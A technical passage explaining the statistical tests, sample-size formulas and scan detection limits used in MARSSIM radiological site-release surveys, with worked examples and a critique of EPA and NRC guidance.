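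| Relative shift | α and β both 1 percent | Both 5 percent | Both 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50 | 26 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 18 | 11 |
| 2.0 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| 3.0 | 27 | 14 | 9 |

The required number of samples rises quickly as the relative shift falls below 1. With both error rates at 5 percent, the same formula gives 89 samples for a relative shift of 0.5. The formula does not include the area of the unit.

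### The Wilcoxon Rank Sum test

Many radionuclides, such as uranium, occur in clean soil and brick. Some instruments also can't tell one radionuclide from another. The counter at the example company registered every beta particle that reached it, whether from cobalt-60 or from the natural potassium in the concrete. In both situations, surveyors also measure a reference area, a similar place that was never contaminated, and apply the Wilcoxon Rank Sum test:

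1. Add the wide-area limit to every measurement from the reference area.
2. Put these adjusted measurements together with those from the survey unit, and rank them all from the smallest (rank 1) to the largest. Tied measurements share the average of their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of the adjusted reference measurements.
4. Compare this sum with the critical value for the two numbers of measurements and α. If the sum is larger, reject the null hypothesis, and the unit passes the test.

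With the limit added, the reference measurements represent a unit that only just meets the criterion. If the real unit exceeds background by exactly the limit, its measurements and the adjusted reference measurements should mix evenly in the ranking. If the unit is much cleaner, the adjusted reference measurements will have most of the high ranks, and the sum of their ranks will be large.

The sample-size formula resembles the one for the Sign test:

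N = (Z₁₋α + Z₁₋β)² ÷ [3 × (Pᵣ − 0.5)²]

This N is the total for both areas. Pᵣ is the probability that a random measurement from the survey unit is lower than a random adjusted measurement from the reference area when the unit's median is at the lower bound of the gray region. For a relative shift of 1, Pᵣ is 0.760 and N is 53.3. Adding 20 percent gives 64, or 32 in each area. The test needs a few more measurements than the Sign test because background also varies and the surveyors have to estimate it.

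EPA allows users with simple sites, such as those who handled only sealed sources that never leaked, to take 30 measurements in each survey unit and each reference area without any planning calculation. This number is based on a relative shift of 1 and error rates of 5 percent.

One reference area can serve many units. The example company compared all 12 of its interior concrete units with the concrete of a similar building on the property next door. This saves work, but an unsuitable reference area affects every comparison. If the neighbor's concrete naturally gave 100 counts a minute more than the company's, each of the 12 units could hold enough cobalt to add 100 counts a minute without the test detecting it. That would be about 5 percent of the company's limit, and a much larger share of a limit set close to background.

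### Where to put the measurements

Both tests depend on samples that fairly represent the unit. If the crew chose where to sample, they might avoid a corner behind the pipes or go straight to a stain on the floor, and α would no longer describe the chance of a wrongful release. Biased sampling can help the owner of a contaminated unit get it released, whereas taking fewer samples does not.

In Class 1 and Class 2 units, surveyors place the measurements on a triangular grid with a random starting point. In Class 3 units, where they expect little or nothing, they pick points at random. The spacing of the grid is

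L = √[A ÷ (0.866 × n)]

where A is the area of the unit and n the number of measurements. The factor 0.866 is half the square root of three, the height of a triangle whose sides are all 1. The surveyors draw two random numbers to fix the first point, lay out a row at intervals of L, and shift each following row sideways by half of L.

Because the starting point is random, every spot on the floor has the same chance of selection. The regular spacing keeps the measurements from clustering and leaving a large gap. A triangular grid leaves slightly smaller gaps than a square one. On a triangular grid with 4-meter spacing, no spot away from the edges is more than 2.3 meters from a measurement, while on a square grid with the same number of points the distance can reach 2.6 meters.

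A grid works badly where the contamination has a regular pattern. If a scraper left thin strips of soil between passes, and the strips were as far apart as the rows of the grid, the samples could miss every strip or hit every one. Surveyors then need a less regular layout.

### A unit that fails

The final MARSSIM describes the survey of one of the manufacturing hall's 140-square-meter Class 1 units, from planning to the final decision. The limit is 1,890 counts a minute above background on the company's counter, which the planners rounded to 1,900.

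Earlier surveys suggested that the concrete held no more than about half the limit, so the planners put the lower bound of the gray region at 950 counts a minute. They expected a standard deviation of 235. The relative shift was therefore (1,900 − 950)/235, or 4.0. Planners would normally reduce such a high value to 3, but here they left it alone. At 4.0, Pᵣ is practically 1, and the formula gives

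N = 10.82 ÷ [3 × (1 − 0.5)²] = 14.4

Adding 20 percent brought the number of measurements needed to 18, nine in the unit and nine in the reference area. The tabulated value for a relative shift of 3 would have given 10 in each.

For nine points on 140 square meters, the grid formula gives a spacing of 4.2 meters, which the surveyors rounded down to 4. Someone with no stake in the result picked two random numbers, 0.322467 and 0.601951. Multiplying these by the 12-meter sides of the coordinate grid put the first point 3.9 meters along one axis and 7.2 along the other. When the surveyors laid out the rest, 10 points fell inside the unit, and they used all 10. The reference area also had room for 10. The table shows the one-minute counts and their ranks.

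| Reference area reading | With the limit (1,900) added | Rank | Survey unit reading | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 284 | 2,184 | 9.5 | 2,174 | 8 |
| 227 | 2,127 | 4 | 2,197 | 12 |
| 202 | 2,102 | 3 | 2,150 | 6 |
| 359 | 2,259 | 17 | 2,067 | 2 |
| 290 | 2,190 | 11 | 2,244 | 16 |
| 378 | 2,278 | 18 | 2,209 | 13 |
| 246 | 2,146 | 5 | 1,784 | 1 |
| 284 | 2,184 | 9.5 | 2,303 | 19 |
| 334 | 2,234 | 15 | 2,504 | 20 |
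| 265 | 2,165 | 7 | 2,221 | 14 |
| **Sum of ranks** | | **99** | | **111** |

The ranks from 1 to 20 add up to 210. If the unit exceeded background by exactly the limit, the ranks of the reference readings would add up to half of that on average, or 105. For the unit to pass at an α of 5 percent, they had to add up to more than 127. They added up to 99, so the surveyors could not reject the null hypothesis, and the unit failed.

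The average is 2,185 counts a minute in the unit and 287 in the reference area. The difference, 1,898, is just under the rounded limit of 1,900 and just over the exact limit of 1,890. If 1,890 is added to the reference measurements instead of 1,900, their ranks sum to 98 and the unit still fails. The medians differ by 1,919. EPA converts both differences back to surface concentrations and finds the unit slightly over the limit.

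Several figures in the text around the table don't match it. The text gives the unit's mean as 2,433 in one place. It also bases its after-the-fact power curve on a standard deviation of 15.4, but the standard deviation of the 10 readings is 182. According to that curve, a unit with more than about 170 counts a minute above background would almost always fail, which cannot be right when the limit is 1,900. The ranks and sums in the table are correct.

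EPA uses the mistaken curve to argue that the unit failed because it was over the limit, not because the test was too weak. The readings in the table support a more modest conclusion. With 10 readings in each area and a standard deviation of 182, the sample-size formula implies that a unit averaging about 1,530 counts above background would pass 95 percent of the time, so the survey was strong enough to clear a unit comfortably below the limit. But a unit truly at 1,850, which meets the criterion, would pass only about one time in eight. The readings don't show whether this unit is slightly above or slightly below the limit, and under Scenario A that uncertainty is enough for it to fail.

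It also failed by a small margin. If every reading in the unit had been 80 counts lower, about 4 percent of the limit, the reference ranks would have summed to 130 and the unit would have passed. For the unit to pass reliably, though, the owner would have to remove much more cobalt than that.

The planners had expected at most 950 counts, but the unit had twice as many. They had also underestimated how much the background varied. Their earlier figure was 283 counts, give or take 17, which is about the variation that random decay alone would produce. The 10 reference readings varied by 56, presumably because concrete differs from one spot to the next. Neither mistake led to a wrongful release. The only effect of the poor cobalt forecast was that the owner paid for a final survey too early.

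The owner could not fairly fix this by repeating the survey until the unit passed. A unit exactly at the limit has up to a 5 percent chance of passing each survey, and up to almost a 10 percent chance of passing at least one of two. The direct remedy is to clean the concrete again and then do a new survey.

### Medians, means and dose

Both tests have a weakness that taking more samples does not fix. The dose depends on the mean concentration, because a resident who uses the whole yard is exposed to all of its soil. A yard with half its soil at zero and half at 280 becquerels per kilogram gives about the same dose as one at 140 throughout. The Sign test, however, counts only how many samples fall below the limit, so a sample at 15,000 counts no more than one at 150.

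The Wilcoxon test uses ranks and has a similar problem. According to *Design MARSSIM WRS One Analyte Test*, a help page for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's survey-planning software, the test compares medians, and it compares means only if the readings in both areas are distributed symmetrically. Readings from contaminated areas seldom are, because a spill leaves a few very high readings and many low ones, which pulls the mean above the median.

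Suppose surveyors take 29 samples from a field with a limit of 140 becquerels per kilogram. They find 40 becquerels per kilogram in 24 of the samples and 900 in the other five. The field passes the Sign test, which requires at least 20 samples below the limit. But the mean is 188, and at that level the resident would receive about 34 millirem a year, more than the permitted 25.

EPA therefore tells surveyors to compare the mean with the limit before they run any test. If the mean is higher, the unit fails regardless of the test, as this field does. EPA also argues that rank tests do well in practice. It cites simulations in which they led to the right decision about the mean even for skewed data, and did so more often than Student's t-test, the usual test for means. The t-test is somewhat more powerful when readings follow a bell curve, but it can be much weaker when they don't. The EPA Science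 Advisory Board found the statistical methods in the draft revision "technically appropriate and highly useful", and most of its advice on them was to explain them more clearly.

The evidence for that confidence is mixed. The simulation study that EPA cites, Hardin and Gilbert's *Comparing statistical tests for detecting soil contamination greater than background* (1993), is, as its title indicates, about telling contaminated soil from clean soil. Testing whether a mean is below a limit well above background is a different task. In *Performance of statistical tests for site versus background soil comparisons*, a technical paper for EPA, Englund first examined the Wilcoxon test, then tried several tests on realistic soil populations. Most of them performed erratically. He concluded that planners should design the sampling and choose the test together, and that the best choice can depend on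 how they expect the contamination to be distributed.

The Sign test is adequate for nearly symmetric data but can be badly wrong when the data are strongly skewed. Analysts often describe soil concentrations with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the concentrations follow a bell curve. If the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, about 69 percent of the soil is below the mean. Suppose the mean is exactly at the limit. Each sample then has a 69 percent chance of falling below the limit, and a Sign test with 29 samples passes the unit about 60 percent of the time, although the test is nominally limited to passing such a unit 5 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is only 0.25, the unit passes about 9 percent of the time.

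Checking the mean first catches only some of these units, because surveyors know only the mean of their samples. Where contamination levels are strongly skewed, the mean of a small sample falls below the true mean more than half the time, because the sample usually includes too few of the rare high values.

The problem is clearest when the contamination sits in small scattered spots. Suppose that 5 percent of a field's soil contains 3,000 becquerels per kilogram and the rest contains 20. The true mean is 169, so the field should fail. With 29 random samples, the chance of missing the spots entirely is 0.95²⁹, or 23 percent. The chance of hitting them exactly once is 34 percent, and the sample mean is then only 123. In both cases the field passes the check on the mean and the Sign test, so it would be released 57 percent of the time unless the single high reading led someone to investigate.

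A confidence limit on the mean handles the second case better. Surveyors calculate

upper confidence limit = sample mean + t × s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation of the samples and t is about 1.70 for 29 samples and 95 percent confidence. They release the unit only if the result is below the wide-area limit. When one sample in 29 hits a spot, s is 553 and the upper confidence limit is 298, so the field fails. The single high reading pushes up the standard deviation as well as the mean, whereas in the Sign test it counts as just one sample above the limit. The earlier field, with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 50, would have an upper limit of 106 and pass. The company's concrete would have one of about 2,010 counts a minute above background and fail, as it did in the Wilcoxon test.

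MARSSIM allows this approach. EPA permits any test whose assumptions fit the data, and it tells surveyors who rely entirely on scanning to compare an upper confidence limit with the wide-area limit. The formula above assumes that sample means are distributed roughly like a bell curve, but with few samples from very skewed soil they aren't. A more cautious version replaces 1.70 with 4.36, based on an inequality that holds for any distribution. The field with a mean of 90 would still pass, at 130. A field with the same scatter and a mean of 100 would reach 140.5 and fail, so the owner would have to clean it further or take more samples.

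Neither version helps when all 29 samples miss the spots. Every reading is then 20, the standard deviation is zero, and the field looks clean. No calculation on those samples could reveal the spots, so surveyors depend on scanning the ground between the sampling points.

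## Evidence from samples when the site is presumed clean

Scenario A works only if a clean unit can be clearly below the limit. Some release criteria make that impossible because they require a site to have "no added radioactivity" or to be "indistinguishable from background". EPA gave these criteria as the reason for adding Scenario B to the second revision of MARSSIM.

Suppose a field contains natural radium, and readings from clean ground have a standard deviation of 10 becquerels per kilogram. If the limit is 10 becquerels per kilogram above background, a clean field is one standard deviation below it. Surveyors who use the Wilcoxon Rank Sum test with error rates of 5 percent then need 32 measurements in the field and 32 in the reference area. For a limit of 5 they need 114 in each, and for a limit of 1 about 2,700. If the limit is zero, a clean field is exactly at the limit, and under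 Scenario A it fails 95 percent of the time, however many samples the surveyors take.

The NRC had described the alternative long before the revision, in NUREG-1505, a draft report on survey statistics whose first revision dates from June 1998. EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM) Appendices* (2026) still refer readers to that draft for more on Scenario B.

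### The discrimination limit

In Scenario B, surveyors presume that the unit meets the criterion. If X is again the concentration of residual radioactivity, the hypotheses are:

null hypothesis: X ≤ action level

alternative hypothesis: X > action level

The action level is the release criterion expressed as a concentration, and it is zero when the criterion is "no added radioactivity". Presuming the site is clean reverses the meanings of the two errors, so a Type I error, with probability α, means holding back a clean unit, and a Type II error, with probability β, means releasing a contaminated one.

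The gray region now lies above the action level. Its upper bound is the discrimination limit, a concentration that the planners choose. A unit at the discrimination limit should pass no more often than β. The relative shift is

(discrimination limit − action level) ÷ σ

and the sample-size formula is the same as before. The radium field therefore needs as many measurements for a given discrimination limit as it did for the same limit under Scenario A. A discrimination limit of 20 becquerels above background would require only 13 in each area.

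Presuming the site is clean makes the survey feasible because the planners accept that units with added radioactivity between zero and the discrimination limit will often pass. It doesn't make a zero limit any easier to measure. A regulator who reads "no added radioactivity" in a survey plan needs to know the discrimination limit to tell how much added radioactivity the survey could miss.

EPA is inconsistent about where a dose-based limit belongs in this scheme. In one passage of the appendices, the release criterion is the action level, at the bottom of the gray region. In another, surveyors test for any excess over background and take enough measurements that most units near the dose-based limit will fail, which puts that limit near the top of the region. The second arrangement is safer because a unit in the gray region would still meet the dose limit even if surveyors released it by mistake.

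### Why a poor survey favors release

An owner who takes too few samples will probably fail under Scenario A but pass under Scenario B, because weak data cannot overturn Scenario B's presumption that the unit is clean. The table shows this for the radium field, with an α of 5 percent and a discrimination limit of 10 becquerels above background.

| Measurements in each area | Standard deviation of the readings | Chance that a unit at the discrimination limit passes |
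|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | About 1 percent |
| 32 | 20 | About 39 percent |
| 5 | 10 | About 60 percent |
| 2 | Any | 100 percent |

With two measurements in each area, the strongest possible evidence of contamination is that both readings from the unit are higher than both from the reference area. On clean ground, that happens by chance one time in six, which is well above the 5 percent ceiling, so the test can never reject the null hypothesis.

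The same percentages apply under Scenario A if the limit is 10 becquerels, but there they are the chance that a clean unit fails. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual, Revision 2* (2022) makes the general point that if planners raised the Scenario A limit to the discrimination limit, the power might not change and the two types of error would switch. The choice of presumption therefore makes little difference for a survey that goes as planned. It matters when the readings are fewer or noisier than expected, because under Scenario A a clean unit is then more likely to fail, which harms the owner, while under Scenario B a contaminated unit is more likely to pass, which harms the site's future residents.

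### The retrospective power check

The 2020 draft of the manual therefore required surveyors using Scenario B to check the survey's power after finishing it. They recalculate the chance that a unit at the discrimination limit would have failed, using the standard deviation they measured instead of the one they forecast, and the number of measurements they actually obtained. If that chance is lower than planned, a passing result is not good evidence that the unit is clean.

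In the second row of the table, the planners expected a standard deviation of 10 but found 20. This lowers the power at the discrimination limit from the planned 95 percent to 61 percent, so the owner can't rely on the pass. To restore the planned power, the surveyors would need 114 measurements in each area or a more precise method. EPA advises against less precise measurements under Scenario B.

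The check makes it unprofitable for an owner to skimp on samples, but it depends on an estimate of the standard deviation. With 10 normally distributed readings, that estimate is typically off by about a quarter. The problem is more serious when the contamination is in a few small spots and every sample misses them. The readings then agree closely, the standard deviation is low, and the survey appears to have had plenty of power.

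### The Quantile test

Because the rank sum test compares medians, it can pass a unit in which a minority of locations are badly contaminated. Surveyors therefore apply a second test, the Quantile test, to any unit that passes the first:

1. Subtract the action level from each of the unit's readings. (If the action level is zero, this changes nothing.)
2. Combine these with the readings from the reference area, and pick out the r largest.
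3. Count how many of those came from the unit. If the count is k or more, reject the null hypothesis, and the unit fails.

The values of r and k depend on the number of measurements and on α. EPA tabulates them for α of about 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 percent, but they can also be worked out by counting combinations. Suppose there are 10 readings from each area. If the unit is clean, each of the 20 readings is equally likely to be among the highest, and the chance that the top four all come from the unit is

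(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) = 4.3 percent

Setting both r and k to 4 therefore gives a test with an α just under 5 percent. Here it is with invented readings from the radium field, in becquerels per kilogram:

| Area | Readings, from lowest to highest | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference area | 31, 34, 36, 38, 40, 41, 43, 45, 47, 50 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Survey unit | 30, 32, 33, 35, 37, 39, 62, 70, 85, 110 | 38 | 53.3 |

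The ranks of the unit's readings add up to 106. The average for a clean unit is 105, and a unit fails the rank sum test only if the sum exceeds 127, so this one passes. But the four highest readings all come from the unit, so it fails the Quantile test. It should fail if the aim is to control dose, because its mean is almost a third above background, even though its median is below background.

The Quantile test is much weaker when only a small share of the unit is contaminated. The next table shows its chance of detection, assuming every contaminated spot reads higher than any clean one. With 30 readings from each area, the unit fails if the five highest readings all come from it. On clean ground, this happens by chance 2.6 percent of the time.

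| Share of the unit that is contaminated | 10 readings in each area | 30 readings in each area |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 7 percent | 12 percent |
| 10 percent | 12 percent | 34 percent |
| 20 percent | 29 percent | 83 percent |
| 40 percent | 73 percent | Over 99 percent |

With 10 readings and a twentieth of the unit contaminated, the test's chance of detecting the contamination is barely above its false alarm rate of 4.3 percent. The test is useful when contamination is spread over at least a fifth of the ground. Scanning is needed to find smaller patches.

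A second test also gives a clean unit another chance to fail, so surveyors divide α between the two. The EPA Science Advisory Board worried that if the Quantile test has little power, giving it half of α weakens the combination. For a shift of one standard deviation across the whole unit, cutting α from 5 to 2.5 percent reduces the power of the rank sum test from about 63 to 48 percent with 10 measurements in each area. With 32 in each, power falls by only a percentage point or two. The board still judged the combination reasonable, given how hard it is to compare means when the data are skewed.

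### The same readings under both presumptions

The concrete floor in EPA's worked example shows how much the result can depend on the presumption. The floor failed under Scenario A because the ranks of the reference readings summed to 99, and they had to exceed 127.

The ranks of the unit's readings add up to 111. Suppose surveyors had instead presumed that the unit was within the same limit of 1,900 counts a minute above background. They could reject that presumption at an α of 5 percent only if the sum exceeded 127. It does not, so the unit would pass. This second calculation is not EPA's, and it omits the safeguards that the draft manual required. The agencies also would not recommend Scenario B here, because the limit is far enough above background for Scenario A to work.

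The two results are compatible because in each case the surveyors failed to disprove what they had presumed. They could reliably identify a unit as clean if it was below about 1,530 counts, or as contaminated if it was above about 2,270. This unit was at about 1,898, nearly in the middle, where the outcome depends mostly on what the surveyors presume.

The Quantile test would not have changed the outcome. Once the limit is added to the reference readings, the four highest values are 2,504 and 2,303 from the unit and 2,278 and 2,259 from the reference area. The unit passes because only two of the four come from it.

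That leaves the power check, whose result depends on the discrimination limit. With a limit of 2,000 counts, the survey would have had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a unit at that level, and the pass would not count. With a limit of 2,300, the survey would have had enough power, and the planners could have released the floor. Planners therefore have to fix the limit before they see the data, because otherwise an owner could choose one high enough to pass the check.

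### How much background may vary

A unit can also differ from its reference area for natural reasons. If one clean field has more radium than the next, a large enough survey will detect the difference and lead surveyors to reject a unit that nobody contaminated. To account for this, the 2020 draft has surveyors measure several reference areas. They check whether the areas differ using the Kruskal-Wallis test, which extends the rank sum test to more than two groups. If the areas differ, the surveyors estimate ω, the standard deviation of background between areas, and set the action level at 3ω instead of zero.

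The EPA Science Advisory Board found this allowance "overly permissive". The NRC had justified the multiplier of 3 in NUREG-1505 with an inequality that holds for any distribution, under which no more than 10 percent of clean areas could exceed the average by 3ω. If background follows a bell curve, however, only about 0.13 percent of clean areas would exceed it by that much, so a unit could pass with considerable contamination. The board suggested a multiplier of about 1.3, which about 10 percent of clean areas would exceed on a bell curve. In the draft's example, ω is 0.74, so the board's figure would lower the action level from 2.2 to just under 1.

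If a lower allowance leaves about one clean area in ten with a natural background above it, some owners will have to investigate, or even remove, soil that was never contaminated. The multiplier determines how often that happens and how much residual radioactivity passes as natural variation, and statistics cannot determine which matters more.

### What the reviewers said

The EPA Science Advisory Board supported including Scenario B. It agreed that Scenario A should be the default and that surveyors should use Scenario B only when Scenario A isn't feasible, which in practice means when the limit is close to zero. It added that the instruments can affect what counts as close to zero. But it asked the agencies to drop or soften wording that made Scenario B sound less desirable, because it is necessary for some sites.

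The board objected most firmly to the agencies' suggestion that the burden of proof moves from the owner to the regulator under Scenario B, and wanted them to retract it. In the board's view, the owner must still use the power check to show that the survey would have detected a contaminated unit.

State regulators had a similar complaint. The Organization of Agreement States (2022), which represents states that license radioactive materials under agreements with the NRC, endorsed comments from New Jersey's environmental agency. New Jersey called it misleading to say that the burden of proof is not on the person designing the survey, because that person must still design an adequate survey, get the regulator to approve the error rates and the standard deviation, and document the results. New Jersey also noted that one of the draft's worked examples seemed to leave out the Quantile test, which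 the draft required for Scenario B.

The final appendices meet some of these requests. The passage on choosing a null hypothesis describes the two scenarios side by side without calling either one less desirable, and EPA works through power curves for Scenario B with the Sign test and the rank sum test. The board had also asked for information on the power of the Quantile test, suggesting calculations for units in which only the top 10, 5 or 1 percent of locations are contaminated. The final appendix on power curves covers only the Sign and rank sum tests, so planners still have to calculate for themselves how small a contaminated share their survey could detect.

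## Evidence from scanning: detection limits and small areas of high activity

A grid of fixed measurements leaves most of a survey unit unmeasured, so it can miss a small hot patch between the points. In the manufacturing hall of MARSSIM's example company, the points were 4 meters apart, or one for every 13.9 square meters of concrete. A round patch 2 meters across covers 3.1 square meters. Because the grid starts at a random point, the chance that a measurement lands on the patch is 3.1 ÷ 13.9, or 23 percent.

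The same grid misses a patch 1 meter across 94 percent of the time, and a patch 4 meters across 9 percent of the time. EPA tabulates this risk in the final appendices for patches of many sizes and shapes. The risk is higher outdoors. In a 2,000-square-meter field with 29 samples, the sampling points are almost 9 meters apart and miss a patch 2 meters across 95 percent of the time.

Surveyors therefore move a detector over the ground between the points. A scan can cover a whole unit in an hour or so, but the detector spends only a second or two over each spot, so it can miss weakly radioactive patches.

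### What a stationary detector can find

The minimum detectable concentration (MDC) is the lowest concentration that a method will detect with a stated reliability. It is easiest to calculate for a counter that stays over one spot. *Overview of a Methodology for Calculating the A Priori Scan Minimum Detectable* (Fortin, Newburn and colleagues, 2023) traces the reasoning to Lloyd Currie's 1968 work.

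The surveyor counts for a fixed time and subtracts a background count of the same length. Let B be the average background in that time. On a clean spot, both counts vary randomly with a standard deviation of √B, so their difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of √(2B). She needs a threshold that a clean spot will exceed only 5 percent of the time:

critical level = 1.645 × √(2B) = 2.33√B

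A source that adds exactly this many counts on average will exceed the threshold only half the time. To exceed it 95 percent of the time, the source has to add a second margin of about the same size. Its own counts also vary, which contributes a small constant, and the result is

detection limit = 3 + 4.65√B

The algebra gives a constant of 2.71, but 3 works better when the background is very low. With no background, a source that averages three counts produces none about 5 percent of the time.

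The example company's counter registered about 283 counts a minute on clean concrete, which gives a critical level of 39 counts and a detection limit of 81. With a 30 percent efficiency and a 126-square-centimeter window, 81 counts a minute corresponds to about 215 decays a minute per 100 square centimeters. EPA lists a higher limit of 425 for the same counter. Both figures are less than a tenth of the wide-area limit of 5,000, so a one-minute count will almost never miss cobalt near the wide-area limit if the counter is directly over it.

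### What a moving detector can find

A surveyor who walks half a meter per second passes over a half-meter patch in one second. She traditionally listens to the detector's clicks and stops when they speed up. The NRC's *Minimum Detectable Concentrations with Typical Radiation Survey for Instruments for Various Contaminants* (revised in 2020) divides this work into two stages. In the first, she keeps moving and should stop at the slightest sign of a source, because checking a false alarm takes only a few seconds. In the second, she holds the detector still for several seconds and decides whether the spot is above background. The first stage usually sets the detection limit, because a source she misses while walking never gets the second check.

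The formula for the first stage is

minimum detectable count rate = d′ × √b × (60 ÷ i)

Here i is the observation interval in seconds, b is the average number of background counts in that interval, and 60 ÷ i converts the result to counts per minute. The index of sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the average counts with and without a source, measured in standard deviations. Planners set d′ by choosing what share of sources at the detection limit the surveyor should react to, and what share of clean spots she may react to by mistake. If they choose 95 percent and 60 percent, d′ is 1.38.

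Suppose that the background is 10,000 counts a minute and the interval is one second. The detector then clicks about 167 times in the interval, and

1.38 × √167 × 60 = about 1,070 counts per minute

This applies to an ideal observer who makes perfect use of every click. For a real surveyor, planners divide by the square root of the surveyor's efficiency, p. The usual planning value of 0.5 gives 1,070 ÷ √0.5, or about 1,510 counts a minute above background.

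In the formula, p is the surveyor's efficiency compared with an ideal observer. If p is 0.5, she does as well as an ideal observer who hears only half the clicks. Halving the clicks halves the signal but reduces the random variation only by a factor of √2, so the source has to be √2 times stronger to be detected with the same reliability. At one point the NRC instead describes p as the probability that the surveyor notices a signal above the limit, which doesn't match how the formula uses it.

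Planners need to know how the detector responds to a particular patch of soil to convert the count rate to a concentration. The NRC's standard patch covers a quarter of a square meter and is 15 centimeters deep, with the detector 10 centimeters above its center. For cobalt-60 and a common sodium iodide detector, each becquerel per kilogram in such a patch adds about 12 counts a minute. The table uses this conversion with the same background and interval, and a hit rate of 95 percent.

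| False alarm rate | d′ | Ideal observer, counts per minute | Surveyor, counts per minute | Surveyor, cobalt-60 in soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1.38 | 1,070 | 1,510 | About 130 Bq/kg |
| 25 percent | 2.32 | 1,800 | 2,540 | About 215 Bq/kg |
| 5 percent | 3.28 | 2,540 | 3,590 | About 305 Bq/kg |

The example company's wide-area limit for soil is 140 becquerels per kilogram. Surveyors could detect a small patch at that concentration only under the assumption in the first row. Taken literally, this assumption means they react during more than half of the seconds they spend on clean ground.

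The NRC compared such assumptions with background readings from clean areas in four states. With an index of 1.38, a two-second interval and an efficiency of 0.75, surveyors would have to react to readings that were, on average, only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean background. The agency tells planners to consider whether they can reasonably expect surveyors to do that.

In one of the NRC's examples, planners try to bring the scan limit for technetium-99 on building surfaces below a hot-spot limit of 2,000 decays a minute per 100 square centimeters. Scanning at one detector width a second gives a scan limit of 2,593, and halving the speed lowers it to 1,834. On a second building material with a higher background, the scan limit is still 2,245 at the slower speed. The planners lower it to 1,955 by raising the accepted false alarm rate from 25 to 35 percent. Scanning more slowly gives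 the surveyors more clicks to judge by, but raising the accepted false alarm rate changes only the calculation unless the surveyors actually stop more often.

The radionuclide matters more than any of these choices. With a two-second interval and a 25 percent false alarm rate, the NRC's scan limit for cobalt-60 in soil is about 150 becquerels per kilogram. For thorium-230, which emits few gamma rays, it is about 78,000 becquerels per kilogram. Scanning more slowly can't make up for a 500-fold difference, so a survey for thorium-230 has to depend on laboratory samples.

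Alpha radiation on surfaces is a different case. An alpha detector may register less than one background count a minute, so a single click is reason enough to stop. The chance of at least one click is

1 − e^(−G × ε × i ÷ 60)

where G is the number of decays a minute under the detector and ε is the fraction that it registers. In the NRC's example, the detector registers 12 percent of the decays and spends four seconds over the spot. It then has a 90 percent chance of clicking at least once if there are 288 decays a minute.

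### How well surveyors perform

The efficiency figure comes from the NRC's *Human performance in radiological survey scanning* (1998), by researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory and the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education. They observed surveyors under realistic field conditions, then measured in the laboratory how well surveyors could tell a source from background. In a test with fixed observation intervals, efficiency was generally no higher than 0.75. It was lower when people moved the detector themselves, because the time over each spot varied. The NRC recommends 0.5 for planning.

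The NRC's 2020 revision reports a more direct test. The experimenters hid radiation sources on a plot of land and behind block walls, then told surveyors to scan everything and mark each spot that seemed above background. Each surveyor worked once with headphones and once without. A technician who had not done the scanning also looked for the sources in the logged readings.

| Trial | Surveyors | Sources in each survey | Found by surveyors | Surveyors' false alarms | Found in logged data | Technician's false alarms |
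|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land, no headphones | 10 | 10 | 84 of 100 | 1 | 90 of 100 | 1 |
| Land, headphones | 10 | 10 | 92 of 100 | 0 | 94 of 100 | 6 |
| Walls, no headphones | 13 | 12 | 110 of 156 | 47 | 76 of 132 | 4 |
| Walls, headphones | 13 | 10 | 103 of 130 | 84 | 78 of 110 | 25 |

The NRC concludes that headphones help surveyors tell a source from background. The land trials support this, because surveyors found more sources without raising more false alarms. The wall trials are harder to interpret, because the share of sources found rose from 71 to 79 percent but false alarms also rose, from 3.6 to 6.5 per survey. A surveyor who became more willing to stop could produce the same pattern while being no better at telling a source from background. The number of hidden sources also differed between the two wall trials, so one may have been easier than the other.

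Results varied more between surveyors than between the two conditions. When they scanned the walls without headphones, one surveyor found 4 of the 12 sources, four found 10 each, and one found 11. The surveyor who found 11 took 68 minutes, against an average of 27. Another surveyor marked 19 clean spots as sources in one survey and 21 in the next.

The surveyors were also told to scan the whole area, but on average they covered only 76 to 81 percent of the land and 67 to 70 percent of the walls. When they scanned land without headphones, those who covered more ground found more of the sources (a correlation of 0.80). On the walls, where many sources were weak, coverage made little difference and the time spent mattered more. The efficiency factor doesn't account for gaps in coverage, because it describes how people judge the clicks they hear, and a detector makes no extra clicks for a source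 it never passes over. The standard calculation also assumes that the detector passes directly above the source, as the NRC notes in a study that models a surveyor's path.

These results probably overstate how well surveyors detect sources in ordinary surveys, because people who know that someone has hidden sources expect to find them. The NRC warns that a surveyor who believes an area is clean may need a much stronger signal before she stops to check, and most of a final status survey takes place on ground that the owner has already cleaned.

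### When nobody listens

Many surveyors now carry a detector that records its reading and position every second. A technician maps the data later and picks out the high readings, often those more than three standard deviations above the background mean. In an example from the NRC, the background averages 9,060 counts per minute with a standard deviation of 580, so the technician investigates anything above 10,800.

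This leaves a complete record for the regulator to check, but using a single threshold for a whole site can miss a source. Suppose background ranges from 7,000 to 12,000 counts across a site, and a hot patch adds 3,000 counts where the background is 7,000. A surveyor would hear the clicking speed up by almost half, but the technician's map would show 10,000 counts, which is within the site's normal range.

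The data used to set the threshold also affect what a scan detects. In a staged survey at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a technician was given readings from an area where 10 small cesium-137 sources had been hidden. All 10 exceeded a threshold based on clean ground. When the technician set the threshold from the test area's own readings, the sources raised the standard deviation and therefore the threshold, and only five exceeded it.

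A detector's display also takes time to respond. If a moving detector spends less than two to four seconds over a patch, the recorded reading may never reach its full value. Stopping gives the display time to reach that value, which is one reason the results also depend on whether the surveyor was listening.

The NRC warns planners not to combine the two methods carelessly, for example by calculating a scan limit for a surveyor who listens to the clicks, then telling surveyors to ignore them and leave the decisions to a technician. The calculated limit would not apply to the survey they actually carried out. But Fortin and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that the NRC had no guidance for calculating a limit in advance when nobody listens to the clicks, and they proposed a method.

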